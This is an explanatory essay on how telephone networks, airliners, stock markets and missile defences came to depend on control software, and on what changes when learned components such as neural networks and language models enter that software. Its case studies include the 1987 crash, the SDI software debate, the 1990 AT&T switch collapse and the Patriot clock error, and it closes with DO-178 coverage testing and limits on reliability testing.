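# How trading, aviation, telecommunications and weapons came to depend on software, and what changes when parts of it are learned

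## What it means for a system to depend on code, and what a learned component is

Control software is code whose output acts on a system without a person carrying out each step. It moves the control surfaces of an airliner, matches orders on a stock exchange, connects telephone calls and steers missiles. Markets, airlines, telephone companies and armed forces have relied on it for decades. Most people notice it only when it fails. On 13 November 2026, for example, a flood of messages overwhelmed the US air traffic control network and grounded thousands of flights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026).

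For most of that history the code was hand-written, meaning that programmers specified each instruction. Some control software now also contains learned components, such as neural networks and language models, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers disagree about whether these components bring a new kind of danger or mostly add to the danger that decades of dependence on complicated code had already created.

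### How code behaves, and how it fails

A specification defines what a component must do for every input it may receive. Kästner (2025), in the textbook chapter *Introduction*, gives the example of a function that computes tax deductions. Its description lists the inputs, requires a positive income and cites the part of the US tax code that determines the answer. One programmer can then write the function, and another can rely on it without reading its code. Large systems, in which hundreds of people work on separate pieces, depend on this division of work.

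A deterministic component gives the same output whenever its input and internal state are the same. An exchange's matching program is deterministic if it always fills the earlier of two equal orders. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) gives the example of a nondeterministic program that receives two simultaneous requests for one resource and picks between them arbitrarily. Determinism guarantees that a fault will recur under identical conditions, but people may not have thought of those conditions beforehand.

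In a tightly coupled system, a fault in one part reaches others before anyone can intervene. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea of tight coupling while studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a tightly coupled process must finish within a certain time once it has begun. strategy+business' *How to become a master of disaster* describes a stock market example, Facebook's first day of trading on Nasdaq in May 2012. Trading failed to open, leaving $3 billion worth of trades unexecuted. Within minutes, programmers traced the problem to a validation check that had been in the code for years. Under pressure, a senior executive had them remove the check, which set off a series of further failures.

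Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, argued that such cascades need both coupling and complexity, where complexity means that parts interact in ways no designer expected and no operator can follow. Perrow favoured building systems in modules, so that a failure in one does not spread to the others. Perrow did not think the theory explained every disaster, and attributed Chernobyl and Fukushima to failures of management, which complexity and coupling made worse but did not cause.

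The last of these terms is common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once. The Ariane 5 rocket carried two guidance units, one of them a spare, with identical hardware and software. About 37 seconds into its first flight, according to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), a software error in converting a number shut down both healthy units, and the rocket broke up. A spare protects against a part wearing out, but not against a mistake that both copies share. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item C-13* adds a variant that is easier to overlook, in which a control system and the protection system meant to guard against its failure may take their readings from the same sensor.

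### Why the dependence stays out of sight

Much control software has no screen and no user. It runs inside radars, machine tools, modems and pumps, and the people who depend on it may not know it exists. CISA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025) cites a case from 2022, when attackers erased the software embedded in thousands of satellite modems as Russia invaded Ukraine. The attack caused 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe to malfunction, although a list of what a turbine needs to run would probably not have included a satellite modem.

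The dependence is even harder to see when other companies own or run parts of the system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs US air traffic control, but the contractor L3Harris has operated its telecommunications network since 2002, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*. When flights at both main Dallas airports stopped for about five hours in September 2025, the FAA blamed repeated failures in a data service from the telephone company Frontier. It also faulted L3Harris for not making sure that the backups worked, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*.

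Old systems stay in use because operators rarely replace a working system outright. They put new equipment on top of the old and add devices that translate between the two. The system that sends safety notices to US pilots failed in January 2023, grounding flights nationwide. The US Department of Transportation said the system was 40 years old when it announced a replacement, though the department had every reason then to stress how decrepit the old one was.

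Software goes unnoticed while it works, but so does a broken backup. Until the main system fails or somebody tests the backup, one that stopped working months ago looks just like one that is ready to take over.

### The "software understanding gap"

On 16 January 2025, four US bodies published a joint report on how poorly people understand this software: CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency; DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency; the National Security Agency; and the Defense Department's office for research and engineering. They define "software understanding" as the practice of building and assessing software-controlled systems to verify that they are functional, safe and secure in normal, abnormal and hostile conditions. An operator with this understanding could ask a question about a system, such as what happens to a pump if a clock is wrong, and get a thorough answer before the system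 went into service.

Operators generally cannot do this today. CISA and its partner agencies say this is because manufacturers have for decades invested far more in producing software than in understanding it. Operators rely instead on manufacturers' attestations of good practice, on monitoring, and on lists of the components inside a product. The agencies call these useful but insufficient for critical infrastructure and national security. Vendors describe some components vaguely and leave others off the lists, and evaluators then skip them. Legal and policy obstacles also keep operators from looking deeply into the software they buy.

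One of the agencies' examples is from 2007, when twelve F-22 fighters flew from Hawaii to Japan. As they crossed the International Date Line, an on-board computer crashed under conditions nobody had expected, and the aircraft lost navigation, fuel and communication systems. A program can fail this way without any random fault, simply because it receives an input its programmers did not consider.

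The report is an appeal for money and attention that relies mainly on competition with China, and it does not measure the gap. Its figure for the cost of defective software to the US economy, over $2 trillion in 2022, combines operational failures with cancelled projects and the replacement of old systems. Several of its cases are break-ins rather than accidents. The admission still matters because it comes from agencies that buy, test and attack software. They count AI systems among the software that needs understanding, but the accidents they list happened in conventional code, and operators were already unable to answer basic questions about their systems before those systems included neural networks.

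### One alarm, written and trained

Suppose an alarm must sound whenever an aircraft is less than 500 feet above the ground, and at no other time. That sentence is the specification. In the programming language Python, three lines meet it:

```
LIMIT = 500    # feet above the ground
def alarm(height):
    return height < LIMIT
```

Anyone who knows the language can tell from these lines what happens at every height. The alarm sounds at 499.9 feet but not at 500. Weather and time of day make no difference, because neither appears in the code. A careful reader can even find a fault. If a broken altimeter returns the special value "not a number", Python evaluates the comparison as false and the alarm stays silent, even below 500 feet. Reading the code shows what it does with any altimeter reading, but not whether that reading is accurate.

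A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, can be trained to do the same job. It takes the height h, in hundreds of feet, and computes a score s = w·h + b. It turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and sounds the alarm when p is above one half. Training, not a programmer, sets the final values of the parameters w and b, using examples that a person has labelled "alarm" (y = 1) or "silence" (y = 0).

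Both parameters start at zero, so p is 50% at every height. The first example is at 600 feet, with the label "silence". A formula called the loss measures how wrong the output is, and the training program moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces it. For this classifier, the program subtracts 0.1 × (p − y) × h from w and 0.1 × (p − y) from b. That makes w = −0.3 and b = −0.05, and the probability of an alarm at 600 feet drops from 50% to about 14%. The probability at 300 feet also drops, to about 28%, although the alarm should sound there. The next low-altitude example moves the parameters back the other way. After many thousands of corrections, they more or less settle.

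Suppose training settles on w = −2 and b = 9.8, and the examples happened to include no heights between 470 and 510 feet. The score then crosses zero at 490 feet, in the middle of that gap. The classifier gets every training example right, but it wrongly gives no alarm for an aircraft at 495 feet.

With two parameters, though, anyone can do the division, find the ten missing feet and correct them. Learned components become impossible to inspect because of their size and the kind of job people use training for, not because of training alone.

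Comparing a number with 500 doesn't require a classifier, but one is useful when an aircraft has to judge its height from a camera, because no one knows how to write down a rule for which arrangements of pixels mean "too low". The usual tool is a neural network, which consists of layers of small units. Each unit computes a weighted sum much like the score above, applies a simple non-linear function and sends the result to the next layer. A network that feeds a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels into one layer of 50 units, followed by a single output, has 500,101 parameters. Training works as before, by showing the network an example, measuring the loss and adjusting every parameter slightly. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the same procedure for networks with millions or billions of parameters, and warns that even a perfect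 score on the training data guarantees nothing about performance on new images.

A reader of this network can see every parameter and multiplication, and with patience could work out the output for a given image by hand. The network is deterministic, so the same image always gives the same output. But the reader cannot tell from looking at the half million numbers which images set off the alarm. No line in the network contains the number 500, and if the training images included no snow, nothing in the parameters would show that. The National Academies committee concludes that inspecting the internals of large networks for such gaps is impossible, though researchers are working on ways to extract explanations from them.

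The specification has also become harder to use. "Sound below 500 feet" is still clear, but it concerns heights, and the network receives pixels. Kästner makes the same point with a function that transcribes speech. Its purpose fits in one line, but the author can only write question marks where the tax function had rules.

### Reinforcement learning, language models and agents

The alarm classifier learned from labelled answers, which is supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, often a simulated one, and receives rewards or penalties instead of labelled answers. Training adjusts its parameters to increase the total reward over time. The result is a policy, a mapping from what the program observes to what it does. To train an autopilot this way, an engineer might reward smooth flight and penalise hitting the ground. Training would then produce whatever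 behaviour scored well under those rules.

A language model is a large neural network trained to predict the next word of a text (strictly, the next fragment of a word) from the words before it. Nobody has to label the training text, because it already contains the word to be predicted. To produce a reply, a program picks a word from the model's predictions, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The program usually picks partly at random, so the component is not deterministic and can answer the same question differently, unless its operator turns the randomness off. After the initial training, developers use supervised or reinforcement learning to fit the model to particular tasks. Gains in capability increasingly come from this "post-training", according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

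An agent is a language model that is given tools and carries out a task over many steps. The model produces text that requests an action, such as running a command or looking up a price. An ordinary program carries out the request and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. (In reinforcement learning, the word has an older, broader meaning that covers any learner that acts in an environment.) An agent whose tools can place orders or change a router's settings is control software.

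### Prediction, testing and explanation

The three-line rule and the camera network differ in whether anyone can predict their behaviour, test them, and explain any failure.

An engineer can predict what the rule will do by reading it. They need to test only a handful of inputs, say 499, 500, 501 and a missing reading, because the code shows that all other heights are treated like one of these. If the rule fails, they can trace the failure to a line of code or to the altimeter. Predicting what the camera network will do mostly requires running it and checking the output. A test on one image is weak evidence about the next because, as Kästner's chapter *Safety* notes, small changes to an input can drastically change a model's output. The immediate explanation for a missed alarm is a calculation with half a million numbers, nearly all of which affected the result.

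That comparison makes hand-written code look better than it is, because no real control program is three lines long. Kästner points out that complete, formal specifications are rare in ordinary software too, and that engineers have long built safe systems out of unreliable parts. A gas tank with thicker walls bursts less often but more violently, while a relief valve makes even a thin-walled tank safe. On this view, a learned model is another unreliable part, and the engineer's task is to design safeguards around it, like the tank's valve. The National Academies committee is less comfortable, finding that the established techniques for catching design errors in conventional software do not generally carry over to components that nobody built from a specification. Much of the disagreement is about how closely a hand-written program of several million lines resembles the three-line rule.

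## 1965 to 1991: Code takes over telephone exchanges, aircraft, markets and missile defence

Large control programs came first to the telephone network. In the earliest exchanges an operator connected each call by plugging a cord into a switchboard. As traffic grew, companies could not hire and seat enough operators, and in the first half of the twentieth century electromechanical switches took over most local calls. The rules these switches followed were built into their wiring, so to add a service, companies had to send technicians to rewire each exchange.

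In May 1965 the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network, opened an exchange in Succasunna, New Jersey, that kept its rules in memory as instructions for a processor. Engineers could now change an exchange's behaviour by loading new code. Their target was no more than two hours out of service in forty years, and they installed a duplicate processor to take over if the first failed. In 1976 the company began installing the 4ESS, a far larger switch for long-distance calls that also ran on stored instructions.

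Airliners were different because pilots already flew them without software. Cables and rods, with hydraulic power on larger aircraft, moved the control surfaces as the pilot moved the controls. Fighter designers had a stronger reason to use computers, since an unstable airframe can turn more sharply but departs from level flight faster than a pilot can correct it. In 1972 NASA flew a fighter with a digital computer between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces, and no mechanical backup.

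The Airbus A320 brought this arrangement, digital fly-by-wire, to airliners in 1988. The pilot's sidestick sends signals to the flight computers, which calculate how far to move each surface. Pulling the stick back sets a target load on the aircraft, measured in multiples of gravity, rather than an elevator angle. However hard the pilot pulls, the software normally keeps the wing from stalling and the load within 2.5 g. To guard against a single fault disabling all the computers, Airbus used two types for pitch and roll, with different processors and separately written software. It also kept a mechanical link to the rudder and the tailplane trim. The certification standards for such software were then only a few years old.

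### The crash of October 1987

In the 1960s, stock exchanges struggled to process trades on paper. For half of 1968 the New York Stock Exchange closed every Wednesday so that brokers could catch up on the paperwork for about 13 million shares a day. In 1976 it introduced DOT, a system that sent small orders electronically from brokers' offices to the specialist, the trader on the floor who handled a given stock. Specialists still set the prices, so at first the software only delivered orders. Toronto's exchange went further in 1977, when a computer began matching buyers with sellers.

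Brokers soon used the same lines to trade hundreds of stocks at once, which became known as program trading. Clerks with order slips could never have finished before prices moved. Index futures, traded in Chicago, are contracts whose value follows a basket of shares. Arbitrageurs compared their price with share prices in New York and bought whichever was cheaper while selling the other. Pension funds used computers for portfolio insurance, a formula that cut a fund's exposure to shares as prices fell, usually by selling futures. Under a typical formula, a fund would sell about a fifth of its portfolio after a 10% fall.

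The formula worked only if the funds could find buyers. By October 1987, funds with $60 billion to $90 billion in shares were using portfolio insurance. After three days of falling prices, the funds should have sold at least $12 billion under the formula by the close on Friday 16 October, but they had sold less than $4 billion. On Monday the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%.

These estimates come from a presidential task force led by the investment banker Nicholas Brady, which reported in January 1988. The Brady report traced the start of the fall to an unexpectedly large trade deficit, which pushed up interest rates, and to a tax bill that threatened company takeovers. It blamed the subsequent decline on mechanical selling by a small number of portfolio insurers and mutual funds, and on traders who sold early because they expected more such selling.

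The task force's main complaint was that shares, futures and options had become one market while their regulators and rules remained separate. It wanted one agency to coordinate the most important rules, and trading halts when prices moved too far. It did not blame computers as such or propose a ban on program trading. On the Tuesday, the New York exchange had closed DOT to index arbitrage, and the task force described prices in near free fall in both cities once the link between them had gone.

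Share prices in Hong Kong and Australia, where hardly anyone used program trading, fell further in October 1987 than prices in New York, so it is hard to blame trading formulas for the whole crash. But the formulas did add a group of very large sellers who all followed much the same rule. No software bug caused this selling, and people still phoned many of the orders through to Chicago.

### Parnas and the program nobody could test

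Air defence had needed machines since the Second World War, when aircraft became too fast for gunners to judge by eye where a shell and its target would meet. The M-9 gun director, an early computer, calculated this point and eventually reached a 90% success rate against V-1 flying bombs, according to *SDI* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. From 1958 the US Air Force's SAGE network fed radar data into digital computers that worked out courses for fighters, which people had previously done with telephones and plotting boards. Ballistic missiles left even less time. The final phase of a warhead's flight may last only 40 seconds, according to the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985).

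In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete, and the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to research one. Its software would have to detect launches, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check which shots had worked. The SDIO asked nine scientists to advise on the computing, including David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of military aircraft. Parnas resigned in June 1985, saying that nobody would ever be able to program such a system reliably (Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*).

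Parnas (1985) set out the reasons in eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, beginning with why other engineering products can be trusted. Continuous mathematics describes a bridge or an amplifier, so a small change in input produces a small change in output, and an engineer who has tested two points can infer something about the points between them. Engineers cannot do this with software, because a program can behave quite differently from one state to the next. Computer chips also have many states, but they consist of many copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively, and programs lack that repetition. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a calculation that testing every possible addition on an eight-digit calculator, at one a second, would take about 1.3 billion years.

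Parnas argued that so much software works because programmers improve it by trial and error. They release a program once they are finding new faults slowly enough, then fix the ones that users find. The armed forces did the same. They flew programmers out to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that carried computers.

A missile defence would have no such period of correction. Only a nuclear attack could test it under real conditions, and the attack would be over before anyone could repair a fault. The programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, and the Soviet Union could change either on the day of an attack. They could not predict the heaviest load, so they could not show that the program would meet its deadlines. They also could not assume that parts would fail one at a time, because an enemy would be attacking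 the system itself.

Parnas did not think mathematical proof could fill the gap. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines with neat mathematical specifications, and nobody knew enough about the battle to write a specification that would make a proof useful. He trusted the artificial intelligence of the day even less. It consisted largely of rules of thumb collected from experts, and its developers added a new rule whenever they found a case the old ones missed.

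The strongest form of the argument is that nobody would have had good reason to trust a missile-defence program before its first use, even though it might conceivably have worked.

### The defenders' replies

The panel that Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, reported in December 1985. It concluded that the software was feasible with technology that could be developed in the next several years. But it conceded that any program of that size would contain errors and that a full-scale test was impossible short of war.

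The group pointed out that nobody had ever tested the American nuclear missile force at full scale either. If missiles hit their targets in 16 of 20 tests, planners can estimate the results of a whole attack, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. The group wanted the parts of the defence to be similarly independent. Satellites would form battle groups that needed little coordination with each other, so that tests of a few groups would indicate how all of them would perform. Closer coordination, for example to avoid shooting twice at the same target, improved performance by only about 20%. Engineers could also run the real code through very large numbers of simulated battles, and continue testing the system with simulated attacks after it was deployed.

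The group criticised the contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and treating the software as something to add later. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* likewise argued that decentralising the system would break the programming into manageable pieces.

Loose coordination protects well against faults that affect one battle group at a time. It protects less against a mistake in code that every group runs, or a new kind of decoy that fools all of them. These would be common-mode failures, and the comparison with missiles holds only where failures are independent.

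Other defenders appealed to experience. Adams, in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, records that Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's largest operating system in the 1960s, saw no reason why existing methods could not produce the software. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, kept draft replies in computer files under the initials JMC. In *Computing for SDI* (JMC, 1985), he objected that no law of computer science ruled out verifying even the most complex programs. In *Statement on SDI* (JMC, 1985), he suspected colleagues of wishful thinking and argued that hardware had caused far more failures in the space programme than software had. If so, there was plenty of room to spend more on software. McCarthy admitted that his impression of the failures came from reading newspapers, and proposed a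 proper survey.

Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, argued that the public telephone network had already demonstrated most of what a battle-management system would need. Parnas agreed that engineers could make a telephone system reliable, because they knew its requirements and could predict its traffic. But the requirements of a missile defence would depend on Soviet tactics. Adams also quotes a letter to Congress from designers and maintainers at Bell Laboratories, who wrote that new equipment rarely worked reliably when first connected to the telephone network, even after rigorous tests.

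The Office of Technology Assessment had both Parnas and Charles Seitz, a member of the Eastport group, on its advisory panel. Its conclusions in 1988 were closer to Parnas's. It found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war, and defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90% of performance. SDIO officials replied that adequate testing would be possible, and that the armed forces had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defence without testing either as a complete system. The office cited the long-distance telephone network as an example of a system whose software had become highly dependable, but only after years of use and modification.

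### The AT&T collapse of January 1990

At about 2:30 p.m. on 15 January 1990, a 4ESS switch in New York City developed a minor hardware fault. *AT&T Crash Statement* (Kemp, 1990) reproduces the company's account of what followed. The switch stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it ran its normal recovery routine, and it sent connected switches messages to hold their calls. Each one marked New York as out of service. When New York was ready, it began sending call attempts again. A switch that received one was supposed to mark New York as back in service and handle the call.

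In mid-December AT&T had loaded new software into all 114 of its 4ESS switches, according to a company manager whom Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*, quotes. The update was meant to give the switches quicker access to a backup signalling network. Burke (1995), in *All Circuits are Busy Now*, reconstructs the faulty passage, which in simplified form looked like this:

```
switch (type of message) {
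  case CALL_ATTEMPT:
    if (the sender is marked out of service) {
        if (the write buffer is empty)
            mark the sender as back in service;
        else
            break;         /* the fault */
    }
    read the message and set the pointers;
    break;
}
use the pointers;
```

Here, `switch` is a command in the programming language C for choosing between cases, and has nothing to do with telephone switches. The first `break` causes the problem because, in C, it jumps out of the whole `switch` block instead of just ending the `if`.

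Suppose two call attempts arrive from New York within a hundredth of a second. The program is still handling the first when it reaches the second, so the write buffer is not empty and the program runs the `break`. This skips the line that should have read the message and set the pointers to its data. The program then runs the last line, which uses pointers that were never set for this message and overwrites data that the switch needs.

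Error-checking code detected the damage and took the processor out of service to restart it. A duplicate processor running the same program took over, but a second pair of closely spaced calls disabled it too. This cut the switch off from the signalling network. By the time it recovered and sent out its backlog of calls, its neighbours had marked it as out of service. These conditions triggered the fault, so each recovering switch could disable the switches around it.

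The network took nine hours to settle. By Burke's figures, almost half the calls placed through AT&T, about 50 million, failed, and the company lost more than $60 million. AT&T carried over 70% of the country's long-distance traffic, and for the first few hours its operators refused to give callers the numbers they needed to reach rival networks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown* (1990).

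Engineers stabilised the network before they understood the fault. They suspended signalling traffic on the backup links, which reduced the load on the processors. The next day they restored the previous program. They then read the new version line by line, found the suspicious passage and reproduced the failure in a laboratory.

AT&T maintained that it had tested the update rigorously and that nobody could have predicted this combination of events. *TCAT Application to AT&T Phone System Crash*, a note promoting a testing tool, argues that the tests cannot have run the faulty branch, because the testers would almost certainly have noticed the result. Both may be right, since few testers would have thought of two calls arriving a hundredth of a second apart just after a neighbouring switch had recovered. But a tool that lists the lines of code no test has run can identify untested code even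 if nobody has imagined the circumstances in which it would run.

The collapse made the telephone network a weaker precedent for missile defence. The network had 25 years of experience with computer-controlled switching, but the December program had been in use for only a month, though it had handled the Christmas rush. Duplicate processors did not protect against a common-mode failure. AT&T also had nine hours to recover, which a missile defence would not have.

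### The Patriot at Dhahran, February 1991

The US Army's Patriot was a mobile air-defence system built to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying over Europe at up to about twice the speed of sound. Its crews could run it manually or let the computer control the interceptors. In the 1991 Gulf War the Army used it for the first time against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew at about five times the speed of sound. On 25 February a Scud hit a barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers and wounding 97. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that no Patriots were fired.

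GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, describes how the Patriot's computer tracked a missile. After the radar first detected a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar then processed signals only from the range gate, a small region around the predicted point. Detecting an object inside the gate confirmed that the target was a Scud. If the gate was in the wrong place, the system lost the missile.

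The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number. It multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds, but 0.1 has no exact binary form. Its binary digits, 0.000110011001100…, never end, just as the decimal digits of one third never end. The computer's registers held 24 bits. Skeel shows in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that cutting the number off after 23 binary places leaves 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), about one part in a million too small. Each tick of the clock therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds.

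The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, or 3,600,000 ticks. Multiplying the two gives an error of 0.3433 seconds. GAO lists the effect on the range gate for different running times:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot officials said the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. At 100 hours the shift was five times as large. The distances in the table imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift at 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far too large for the system to track a Scud.

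Skeel points out that the rounding error alone does not explain the failure. To predict a missile's next position, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If both pulse times are too small by one part in a million, so is the interval between them, and that error is far too small to matter. The program had been tracking targets that way for years.

The large error came from an incomplete update. When programmers adapted the software to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate routine for converting clock time, but they did not insert it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled and the interval came out 0.3433 seconds too long.

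The Army already knew that something was wrong, because on 11 February it had received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for that long. They never worked out when the system would stop tracking altogether, although the shift grew in proportion to time and a single multiplication would have given the answer. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

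Even a correct range gate might not have saved the barracks, since, as Skeel notes, there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. (In 2003 the system failed in the opposite way, by shooting down friendly aircraft.)

Parnas had warned that weapons software depends on assumptions about the enemy, and that programmers make it reliable by correcting it in the field. The Patriot's designers had assumed slower targets and a few hours at each site. The Army modified the software six times during the conflict. Parnas's opponents could fairly reply that the corrections were working, since engineers had found this fault and fixed it within days. The engineers found it because Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders also had recorders but didn't use them, because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

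## 1985 to 2000: How engineers made critical code predictable, and what testing cannot show

The Army could correct the Patriot's software between attacks, but airliner code can't be debugged on passenger flights, so the people who build and approve airliners need reasons to trust it before it flies. Since the 1980s they have followed a standard called DO-178, issued by RTCA, a US body where manufacturers, airlines and regulators agree on technical rules. RTCA issued version A in 1985, B in 1992 and C in 2011.

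### From a hazard to a line of code

The process begins with the aircraft. Safety engineers work out what would happen if each function failed, and the worst outcome sets the level of the software behind it. Level A, as Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, define it, covers software that could prevent continued safe flight and landing. The higher the level, the more the tests must cover:

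| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | All requirements, and the code to a standard called MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | All requirements, and both outcomes of every decision in the code |
| C | Major | All requirements, and every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | High-level requirements only |
| E | None | Nothing |

Suppose the altitude alarm should now sound only if the aircraft is below 500 feet and either its landing gear is up or it is sinking fast. Engineers break this high-level requirement down into low-level requirements that a programmer can turn directly into code. These specify, for example, how many feet per minute count as "fast" and what to do when the altimeter gives no reading. Programmers write the code from the low-level requirements, and testers write tests from the same requirements, including tests with abnormal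 inputs.

Traceability is the ability to link each requirement to the code that meets it and the test that checks it, and back again. A reviewer can follow the links forward to find requirements that nobody implemented or tested, and backward to find code that isn't linked to any requirement. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), such code counts against the manufacturer even if it works correctly. Someone other than the author has to be able to check the evidence, and higher levels require more independent checking.

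Tests written from requirements can miss parts of a program, because programmers always create some structure that the requirements do not mention. So engineers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program's internal logic the tests have exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) stresses that coverage is a measurement and not a way of testing. When engineers find code that no test has run, they look for a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. They may not simply read the code and write a test to match, because such a test would tend to treat whatever the code does as correct and could never reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot.

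### Four tests for three conditions

In Python, the new alarm comes down to one decision with three conditions:

```
if low and (gear_up or sinking):
    sound_alarm()
```

A single test that sets off the alarm runs every statement. Two tests, one with the alarm sounding and one without, cover both outcomes of the decision. But if the aircraft isn't sinking in either test, nobody will know whether that condition works.

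Testers could try all eight combinations here, but the number doubles with each added condition. Hayhurst and colleagues report that level A software from five airborne units included two expressions with 36 or more conditions. At 100 tests a second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is the compromise. For each condition, the tests must include a pair in which only that condition changes and the outcome changes with it. A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests, so the alarm needs four:

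| Test | Low | Gear up | Sinking fast | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | sounds |
| 2 | yes | no | no | silent |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | sounds |
| 4 | no | yes | no | silent |

Tests 1 and 4 differ only in height, tests 1 and 2 only in the landing gear, and tests 2 and 3 only in the rate of descent. If the programmer had typed `and` instead of `or`, tests 1 and 3 would fail.

However, these four tests would not catch a missing pair of brackets. Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so `low and gear_up or sinking` sounds the alarm whenever the aircraft sinks fast, even at 30,000 feet. The faulty line gives the right answer in all four tests, which also achieve full MC/DC on it. Testers would catch the mistake if they replaced test 4 with one in which the aircraft is high and sinking fast with its gear down. The new set also satisfies MC/DC, so whether testers find a fault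 can depend on which qualifying set they choose.

Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* cites a survey in which many developers considered the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. Companies rarely publish their test results, so Dupuy and Leveson ran a trial on about 6,000 lines of code that controlled the orientation of a scientific satellite. They began with functional tests, which checked what the software was supposed to do, then added tests until they reached MC/DC. The functional tests had mostly missed the error-handling code, such as the response to a failed magnetometer. The added tests took about 40% of the total testing time. They found important errors that the functional tests could not have detected, and some that a weaker coverage measure would have missed.

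This was only one program, but it is better evidence than the complaints, which came with no data. Dupuy and Leveson also accept one of the critics' points, that MC/DC has no direct connection to safety requirements. It requires the same testing for a harmless condition as for a dangerous one.

### Three billion hours

The usual target for a critical system on an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that this target is less extreme than it sounds. If a system only just met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

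Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software can have a failure rate, even though it does not wear out, because its inputs vary randomly. The faults are in the program from the start, and it fails when an input triggers one. If every input has the same small chance of triggering a fault, failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, and the probability of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt).

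Suppose testers want 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ. They need a test so long that a program with a failure rate of λ would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without failing:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

The testers therefore need about three times as many failure-free hours as the average interval between failures that they want to rule out. The table shows how long that takes for one unit running day and night, and for 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,300 hours a year:

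| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | One unit | 1,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours' flying each |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 11 months |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 900 years |

Over its 30-year life, such a fleet would fly about 100 million hours, a thirtieth of the hours required in the last row. The calculation also assumes that the test inputs resemble real ones, that somebody notices every failure and that nobody changes the program. After a change, the earlier hours no longer count in full, because the change may have introduced a new fault.

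Butler and Finelli considered whether engineers could extrapolate from debugging instead. A program fails less often as programmers remove faults, so engineers might fit a curve to its failure rate and predict when the rate will be low enough. Butler and Finelli tried this on an experimental program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% after six corrections. The curve implied that the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause failures most often tend to be found first, so each correction improves the program less than the one before. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

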